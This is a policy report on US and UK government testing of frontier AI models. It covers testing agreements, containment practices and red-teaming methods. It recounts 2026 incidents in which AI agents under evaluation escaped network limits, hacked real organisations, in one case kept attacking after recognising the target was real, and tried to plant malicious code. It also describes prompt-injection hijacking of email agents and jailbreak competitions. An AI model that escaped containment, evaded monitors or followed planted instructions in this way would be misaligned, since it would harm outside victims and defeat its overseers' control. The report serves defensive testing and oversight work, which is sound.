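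According to the article, White House officials had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive partly corroborates this. It had linked to the announcement and later added an editor's note that the press release had been taken down.

If the halt was only meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research on 8 November, and nothing public suggests that the assessments had resumed by early December. The centre did work with the NSA and CISA on the October guidance about AI agents that escape their operators' control, so the restriction seems to apply to findings about particular models and not to advice on methods.

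Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, cited as examples of what the public has lost CAISI's published assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid insecure products. It is hard to see why such assessments need to be secret, since anyone can download and test the models. The public has probably lost less information about American models because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public results.

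CAISI has also lost leaders. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan in October to move three senior officials out of the centre. A month later, the Associated Press described the centre's informal reporting to a White House office, which also suggests a shift towards the White House.

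No public document divides the testing between CAISI and the NSA. In practice, the NSA decides whether a model is covered and leads classified cyber tests. CAISI has the agreements with companies, can test for other dangers and helps write public guidance. Both have reason to test hacking ability, so a developer may have to submit the same model twice. It should first ask whether CAISI will share its results with the NSA and whether the NSA will accept them.

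The two agencies still work together, as they did on the October guidance that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. But on 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a statement about AI and cryptography without NIST, which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards. Two documents are limited evidence, but they suggest that the security agencies now make more of the public statements about what models can do, while CAISI concentrates on how to test and manage them.

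### Who checks the NSA

The NSA both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu's proposal for the science policy group Federation of American Scientists, objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark gives a model credit only if it breaks into a network without help. A model that needs one hint from a human would score zero, although it could be extremely useful to a criminal. The people who chose that scoring rule may not notice the problem when they apply it.

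Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmarks, and the NSA director must consult other officials before making a decision. They may well spot some errors, but they all work for the same administration, and the director does not need their agreement.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These organisations, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government. They have experience in AI and cybersecurity and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services under FedRAMP.

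An extra assessor would add time and expense. Liu replies that the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This addresses the expense better than the delay, because checking every model could take up much of the 30 days. The centres could work faster by checking the benchmark before the NSA uses it and then reviewing a sample of decisions.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is a fair objection to relying on private evaluators, but it applies less to centres that already do classified work and would only check the government's tests.

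The independence of the centres in Liu's proposal is a bigger problem, because they depend on Pentagon contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would have little reason to please a developer, but some reason to avoid embarrassing the NSA. It would help to give them the right to report disagreements to Congress, in classified form if necessary.

### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

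The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made a narrower objection when the order came out. He wrote that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label "covered frontier model".

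The label creates no legal duty under the order. The NSA cannot benchmark an unreleased model it does not have, so a developer that does not take part can probably avoid the label until launch. After that, the label could matter to customers or to officials with other powers over the company.

Events soon after the order made the critics' fears more plausible. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere. War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, reported that the requirement applied even to the company's own employees. The letter is not officially public, but Bloomberg reported its contents. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, before the administration lifted the restrictions that had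 caused the loss.

Lutnick's letter shows how little protection section 3(c) gives a developer. A company considering refusing a voluntary test knows that the government can restrict its products by other means, and at short notice. The letter does not show that the testing framework is a licensing system, because it arose from a dispute over export controls and did not rely on the framework.

Supporters see the order as a light arrangement. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), it gives the government an "early look" at powerful models and creates no mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would go further. It would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would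 have 30 days for its review and could get 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before launching, unless the government missed its deadline.

A developer can still release its model without following the order's process, which the bill would generally not allow. There is no publicly known case of officials blocking a release because a company declined the tests. Calling the process "licensing" therefore overstates the evidence. But the critics are right that developers may feel pressure to take part, and the unpublished framework could contain conditions unknown to outsiders.

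### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A developer cannot effectively challenge a score if it has not seen the test. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. It would then have trouble deciding which abilities to restrict.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the tests secret. The tasks may involve unpatched flaws or reveal which techniques the NSA expects from foreign hackers. If developers saw the tasks, they could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer mean much. Budd wants CAISI to publish more but accepts that foreign governments could steal American technology or attack the systems that depend on it.

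The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and publish the data. The comparison is imperfect because a full account of a successful hacking test could help someone hack, whereas crash data help buyers and manufacturers without helping anyone cause a crash.

The December statement on cryptography shows the difficulty. The agencies confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Naming them before repairs were ready might have helped criminals. But a bank cannot tell from the statement whether it has a problem, and outside experts cannot check the agencies' conclusion.

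Keeping testing methods secret does more harm when the methods are immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent has to book a flight, for instance, a test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. Outside researchers could find this sort of weakness only if the method were published.

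The agencies could publish the types of attack, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and how often a second team gets the same result, while keeping the tasks and the threshold classified. Budd similarly asks the administration to let CAISI work with the NSA and publish where possible. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These would help a hospital or power company find out whether it qualifies, and NIST could publish them without revealing anything about the benchmark.

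Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration treats model safety as a matter for national security officials and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. More openness about the NSA's benchmark would not resolve his objection, because the benchmark measures only hacking ability.

### Britain's agreements and American limits on sharing

UK AISI, part of the technology department DSIT, has no more power than CAISI to demand a model, so it also depends on developers' cooperation. Developers may find it simpler to deal with, because Britain has no equivalent of the NSA director's decision about covered models.

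Microsoft has voluntary agreements with both institutes, and the British text does not appear to be public either. Crampton's reason for working with CAISI is that companies need governments' security expertise, which applies equally to UK AISI. A developer with both agreements can give its model to each institute directly, so British testers do not have to rely on CAISI's findings. This is useful now that CAISI no longer publishes them.

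It is unclear how far American rules limit this. Executive Order 14409 does not mention foreign governments, but the unpublished framework might, which is why Conner raises the question. It is also unclear whether UK AISI could be a trusted partner under the order. If it were, American agencies could have a covered model for up to 30 days before the British testers received it.

Export controls are a more definite limit. Most of UK AISI's staff are presumably "foreign persons" under American law, so Lutnick's letter would have required Anthropic to get a licence before giving them Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The administration has since lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA, and no public rule appears to prevent American developers from sharing models with UK AISI in general. The administration could still impose a similar restriction on another model.

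Classified findings are harder to share than the models themselves. If the NSA discovers a dangerous ability in a model and classifies the details, the developer cannot freely share them with the British government. The NSA may be able to share the result with its British counterpart, GCHQ, because the two agencies have exchanged intelligence for decades, but the result might still not reach UK AISI's testers.

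A British agreement with an American developer should require the developer to check whether it needs an export licence before anyone books the test. It should also settle what happens to the testers' accounts, copies and unfinished reports if the American government withdraws permission during the test.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 President Trump and several leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact under which the companies monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

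On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They set dates for some of the work, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
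- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Accord deals with a danger that tests before release can miss. An AI agent might break out of its restrictions during training, months before a government tester sees it. The company's staff are in the best position to notice, and an auditor with regular access could check whether they responded properly.

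The value of an audit depends largely on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see. If a company pays the auditor, writes the standards and controls access to its computers, it could pass an audit without having good controls. The commitments announced on 3 December do not require auditors to publish their findings or send them to the government. Four weeks is also very little time to hire a good auditor.

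The Accord also covers a different set of companies from CAISI's agreements. Meta and Nvidia attended the December meeting but are not among the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but was not on the White House's list for the meeting. Signing the Accord does not commit a company to submit its models to CAISI or the NSA. A government team negotiating a test with a signatory could ask for the auditor's report before testing starts and use it to decide what to test first.

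## Giving testers access and containing the test

An agreement has to settle how much of a system the testers may see and use. More access usually helps them find more flaws, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets, and no real attacker could reach some of the flaws they find. More access can also be dangerous. In 2026 several experienced AI testers lost control of the agents they were testing, and the agents attacked outsiders.

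### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is an ordinary account on the public product. Testers can use it to find jailbreaks, agent hijacking and faults in the surrounding software that real attackers could also exploit. The developer has to do little beyond promising not to ban the testers. But bans are part of the defence, so an attack that takes 400 attempts may look worse than it is if the company would have closed a normal user's account after 20. Testers can also mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Another limitation is that this testing takes place after launch, when criminals already have the same access.

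With early access, testers use a model through the developer's own service before the public can. They look for the same flaws while there is still time to fix them quietly. The developer gives up some engineers' time and risks a leak about an unannounced product. The main problem is that developers keep changing a model until launch, so testers might report a jailbreak that the finished filter blocks and miss another that a late change introduces. They should save a day or two to retest the version that the developer will release.

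Giving testers a model with reduced safeguards lets them see what it can do when nothing stops it and check each safeguard separately, but the developer has to trust outsiders with a version it would never sell. The agreement should list exactly which safeguards are off, because "reduced" can mean different things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of models that ran without the company's usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions instead, which lack that training. Testers who receive a model that kept its safety training may still be measuring refusals.

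Results from these models can greatly overstate the danger of the public product. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while attempting the same kind of hacking task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. This is the company's own figure, and it concerns what the model does on its own initiative, so it does not show that ChatGPT is a hundred times harder for a determined criminal to misuse.

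At the next level of access, testers can see how the defences work, including design documents and records of which monitor caught which attempt. OpenAI has given UK AISI some access of this kind. A tester might learn that one filter missed an attack and a second barely caught it, then look for an attack that gets past both. The developer is giving testers information that helps them beat its defences, and an outsider without that information might never find the same attack.

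Design documents can also make a system look safer than it is. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run those monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Testers need to see a monitor working on the system they are testing.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Testers with the weights can make unlimited attempts, calculate which inputs are likely to fool the model, search for behaviour planted through data poisoning, and see how easily retraining removes the safeguards. The developer could lose a great deal by sharing them, because a thief who took the weights from a government computer would have the product. Someone who can only use the developer's website could not carry out some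 of the attacks calculated this way, but those attacks are realistic against a captured drone or an open-weight model. Testing either without the weights therefore makes it look safer than it is.

At the deepest level of access, the government runs a copy of the AI system inside a classified network, where testers can use questions based on intelligence and data similar to what the eventual users will have. The developer must support a copy that it cannot watch or repair from its own offices. The results may be misleading because an agent that normally looks things up online will do worse without the internet. The copy also goes out of date, and it runs without the company's monitoring tools unless someone rebuilds them inside the network.

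A sensible way to combine these levels is to search for flaws with deep access, then try to reproduce each one through the public product. If testers can't reproduce a flaw that way, an insider or someone who steals the model may still be able to exploit it, but fixing it is less urgent. Each report should state what access the attack needed.

### Running a classified test

For a classified test, the agency needs testers who have security clearances and understand AI, and the company needs at least one cleared engineer who can get the model running and be told what the testers found. Clearances can take months, so a company that waits for its first classified finding before nominating anyone for a clearance will probably learn about the flaw after launch.

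Moving the model onto a closed network is also slow. The agency needs enough specialised chips inside the network and has to inspect the model and its supporting software before they go in. Agents often download extra software as they work, which they cannot do there, so someone has to predict what they will need. The results need another review before they leave the network, because a transcript may contain secrets from the test questions.

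The agency should encrypt the weights, record everyone who opens them and agree on a date for deleting them. Its test questions need similar protection from the developer, because the company's logs will contain any secret questions that testers type into its service. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on sequestered data, which is withheld from the models' developers.

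Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days for all this. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying these are calendar days, which leaves about 21 working days. If installation takes six and writing the report takes five, the testers have ten days to attack the model. They could save time by rehearsing the installation with an older model from the same company.

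More staff would also help. In May 2026, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

### Testing without sharing secrets

Privacy-preserving evaluation, which NIST is researching with OpenMined, is meant to let both sides keep their secrets during a test. It might work like this:

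1. The developer and the agency inspect the test program and agree on the only result it may release, such as the percentage of correct answers.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the agency encrypts the questions. Each loads its part into a machine that neither can look inside.
3. The machine unlocks both, runs the program, releases the percentage and erases everything else.

The sealed machine could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it is running. Both sides would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Another option is to compute on data that stays encrypted, but this is still far too slow for the largest models.

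An agency that could run one question at a time would learn from the scores whether the model answered each one correctly, which might be more than the developer agreed to reveal. The program should therefore require a minimum number of questions per run and limit the number of runs.

Organisations have used these techniques to calculate simple statistics from data they could not share. There is much less evidence that they work for testing leading AI models, so an agency that needs an answer this year should not depend on the techniques.

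It is also better suited to exams than to red-teaming. A human attacker reads the model's reply before choosing what to try next, and can't do that if the machine releases only a final score. Faulty tasks are also harder to notice, because a score alone doesn't show whether a task is broken or just hard. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution.

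Sealing the test also makes containment harder. If neither side can see what an agent is doing, they can't tell whether it is trying to get out. Privacy-preserving evaluation is therefore safest for models that only answer questions and have no tools or network connection.

### How containment failed in 2026

OpenAI ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the failures were mostly its own. It had blocked its agents' internet access but left them connected to an internal service for installing software. That service could reach the internet and had security flaws that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the safeguards and monitors it used elsewhere.

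OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour.

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the breach. In late May, one team saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led on-call staff to the message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations, but the leaders handling the breakdown did not understand the significance of the message board. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

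They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June were outside that period, so public information about them comes largely from OpenAI.

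After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The contractor Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet. Irregular had also given a fictional target the same name as a real website.

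Neither company had checked the connection properly, watched the logs as the tests ran or read the transcripts closely enough afterwards. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July. The two victims it had contacted by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic says that both companies made mistakes and that it is making changes as if it alone were responsible.

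Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is mostly fair, since the company had told the models that nothing they could reach was real. But in all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. A newer research model stopped by itself when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic accepts that three accidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. Testers should not rely on a model to notice their mistakes.

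Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A contractor may build test environments for several AI companies, so one faulty setup could cause breaches at all of them. A contractor that finds a fault should have to tell every client that uses the same environment.

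Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

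UK AISI was responsible for the setup. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which is normal in such tests, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people. Mistakes in some of its instructions led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task's limits to finish it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute admits that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable.

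Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents will misbehave. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI made different mistakes with their networks, but none of them properly monitored the agents as they worked. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, so monitoring designed for the test could have prevented much of the trouble.

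### The October 2026 practices

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 apply particularly to unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to a CISA statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This makes them relevant to government testers and their contractors as well as AI companies.

The agencies want to prevent what they call an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. According to National Law Review, the agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker's planted instructions caused it. A red team that tests agent hijacking will deliberately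 cause such actions, so its agreement should require the same response to them as to control incidents.

In practices 1 and 2, which cover preparation, the agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access it needs, discard the test machines after use where possible, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Operators should assume that agents will find mistakes in the setup. Before a test, they should have people and AI systems attack the controls, using AI only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The agencies also recommend drills, outside auditors and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before the test starts. Anthropic and Irregular might have found their open connection if either had followed this advice.

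Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. The operator defines what each agent may do, then monitors the model, the software that runs it, the computer and the network. The operator should also plant "canaries", such as a fake password that sets off an alarm when someone uses it. The agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the monitors' records. The operator should test the monitors, because an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitoring software that reads it.

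*Respond (practices 5 and 6).* The operator should automatically stop the agent involved, pause similar agents, cancel any passwords they obtained and look for anything they left behind. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that stopping one computer may not be enough when an agent can use several connected services. The operator also needs to preserve the model, the test environment and the logs, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions and repeating the test may not reproduce the incident. People should verify the main facts, and any AI used to check them should come from a different model family.

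A rule that OpenAI adopted after the break-in would be useful in contracts. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue in June had no such deadline. Thirty minutes may still be too long for a fast agent. MeriTalk reported that workshop participants warned that agent failures could happen faster than people can respond.

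*Recover (practice 7).* Before restarting, the operator should rebuild from clean copies, fix the flaws the agent used and confirm that every alarm and shutdown control works. It can replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. OpenAI's July restart shows why this is necessary, because rebuilding one service kept the agents offline for less than a week. If the incident happened during training, the repair must also avoid rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

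Under practices 8 to 10, the operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach another target. The operator should meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details with CAISI and the NSA. It should also inform the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

A fixed deadline would be better for victims. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim with 90-day logs would have six days left to save the evidence. The author has an interest in stressing the danger because his company sells security services, but his objection is sound.

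The practices are not law, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. An agency can make them binding for its own tests by writing them into the agreement.

### A pre-test checklist

The NIST workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' duties. The developer, the agency and any contractor could sign the following list before the first run. Its deadlines are suggestions.

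1. **Version.** The developer has identified the exact model, listed every safeguard that is off and said how the model differs from the planned release.
2. **Responsibility.** The parties have named one person responsible for each of the model, the test environment, the network and the monitoring. Contractors have accepted the same duties as the main parties.
3. **Connections.** Someone who did not build the environment has tried to reach the internet from inside it, directly and through every shared service. This person will try again after any change.
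4. **Internet access.** If the test needs the internet, the agency has recorded why and approved each address that the agent may contact.
5. **Instructions.** The agent's instructions match the real setup and state what is off limits, including contact with real people. No fictional target shares a name or web address with a real organisation.
6. **Tasks.** A tester has completed each task by the intended route. If nobody can, the parties have removed the task or told the agent that it may stop and report failure.
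7. **Separation.** Agents on separate runs cannot exchange messages or find each other's files, unless the test is meant to study cooperation.
8. **Monitoring.** The monitors have caught a planted violation, and the agent cannot alter them or their logs.
9. **Stopping.** A named person is on duty for the whole test and can stop every agent without asking permission. The team has practised this and recorded how long it took.
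10. **Secrets.** The parties have agreed who may see the weights, questions and transcripts, and when each side must delete its copies. For a classified test, the developer has named a cleared engineer who can receive the findings.
11. **Notification.** The parties will tell each other about an incident or near-miss within an hour and tell any identifiable victim within 24 hours. They will keep the logs for at least a year.
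12. **Approval.** A senior official from the agency and a senior manager from the developer have accepted the remaining risks in writing. Both must sign again before the test restarts after an incident.

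## Red-teaming a language model or AI agent

Once testers have access to a model and a safe place to run it, they must decide, in order, who the adversary is and what they want, what counts as a successful attack, who or what will attack, how many attempts to make, and what to compare the results with. A mistake at any step can make the measured success rate nearly meaningless, even if it is precise.

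Take an agency that wants to give its staff an AI assistant that reads and answers their email.

### Naming the adversary and the goal

The agency could ask whether a stranger who sends an employee one email can make the assistant forward confidential files. That question specifies what the attacker wants and controls, whereas "Is the assistant secure?" is too vague to test. The testers should also write down what the attacker knows, such as whether the stranger has seen the assistant's instructions.

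What an attacker knows can greatly change the result. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition with UK AISI and several developers in which participants tried to hijack AI agents through emails, files and web pages. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually have to find this out themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single planted message. This claim is a little too strong, because a foreign intelligence service may have better attackers than a public competition attracts.

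Testers who skip this step often can't explain later how an attack would reach the system. For example, a tester who types a malicious instruction directly into the assistant's chat window is imitating a dishonest employee, so the result is weak evidence about attacks by strangers who send email.

### Deciding what counts as success

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and people can disagree about what counts as either. Testers should define both before they start, because after a week without a success they may be inclined to count a near-miss as one.

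The January 2025 study in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task with a planted harmful instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in these scenarios and improving the software before relying on it. A broken scenario can make an agent look safe, because attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. If no attack ever succeeds in a scenario, even against a weak model, the scenario may be broken.

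Gray Swan's competition set a harder condition, counting an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final message to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the message. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but the official attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attacks also met the conditions for the message. A buyer who cares about stolen files, whether or not the user notices, would want the higher number. Testers who use a language model as a judge should also have people score a sample, in case the judge is too strict or too generous.

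The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

An average success rate can also hide the attacks that matter most. CAISI separately examined five malicious instructions, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Overall, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time, but running a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks, had a high success rate individually. The agency with the email assistant should get a success rate for each harmful goal.

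### Choosing who attacks

Skilled people are best at finding new attacks. They can read a refusal, guess why it happened and combine two weaknesses that look harmless separately, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent. But they are slow, and another team might get a different result.

Red-teamers can report how long they took to get past a system's safeguards. UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Officials can interpret hours of expert work more easily than a percentage, but once somebody publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes.

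Automated red-teaming can try more attacks than manual testing. A program, often another language model, writes thousands of variations and keeps the most effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes both a check against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and new rounds of automated attacks. The check can confirm that earlier repairs still work, but it is poor evidence about attacks nobody has tried. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

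The usual problem with automated attacks is that the attacking program learns to get high scores from the scoring program without getting real help from the model under test. It may report hundreds of "successes" in which a chatbot agreed to help and then wrote nonsense. Someone has to read a sample of the transcripts to find these false successes.

A competition brings in many more people with different ideas. One run by Gray Swan lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants. They tried to hijack 13 models from nine developers in 41 scenarios, in which the models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Participants hijacked every model at least once. The success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini, and more capable models were not reliably harder to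 hijack.

These results are for models rather than finished products, because the organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside a model. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may affect their resistance to attacks. Participants chose what to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. Participants saw the models only under random names, so they could not easily favour one. But several developers, including Anthropic, helped design the scenarios. A government buyer should prefer scenarios that no competing supplier helped write.

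The organisers later tried a selection of successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less resistant model, never worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A team that wants a reusable collection of attacks should therefore develop them against the most resistant model it can get.

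According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the centre helped with the analysis and will use the competition's data to improve its own tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate, earlier competition that involved 22 models and 1.8 million attacks.

An agency can't hold a public competition to test a secret system, but it could have two cleared teams test the system separately and compare the flaws they find. If the two lists hardly overlap, the system probably has many more flaws that neither team found.

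### Repeating the attempts

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single attempt provides little evidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the results of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2%, the email assistant resists 98% of attacks, but a stranger who sends 50 emails has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

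The true success rate may be above zero even if every attempt fails. After 300 failures, testers can calculate a 95% upper bound on the success rate, p, by finding the value at which 300 failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, here 3/300, gives a good approximation.

An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1%, testers would need to see about 3,000 attempts fail in a row.

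The bound also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, so if all 300 attempts were variations on one trick, it applies only to that trick.

The independence assumption fails for real attackers because they learn from each refusal and share whatever works, so their chances can rise as they go. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found effective methods then and reused them. A tester who stopped after 300 failures would have missed this. Their paper also cites research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

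The formula can also overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance of working on each try, practically all of them would have worked at least once. The actual rate was lower, evidently because some attacks work almost always and others almost never.

The competition's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios in the main rounds, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten about 30 scenarios, but they beat only 13. This estimate is rough because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly across scenarios. Testers should report both how many scenarios they beat and how many attempts succeeded,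 because readers can't work out one from the other.

Testers should also rerun every successful attack. The competition judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model. Against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. An attack that works one time in ten is still a flaw if the attacker can easily retry it, but the developer needs to know the success rate to check whether a fix worked.

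### Comparing with a baseline

An attack success rate of 5% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the success rate of the same attacks on the previous version of the model or of older attacks on the current version.

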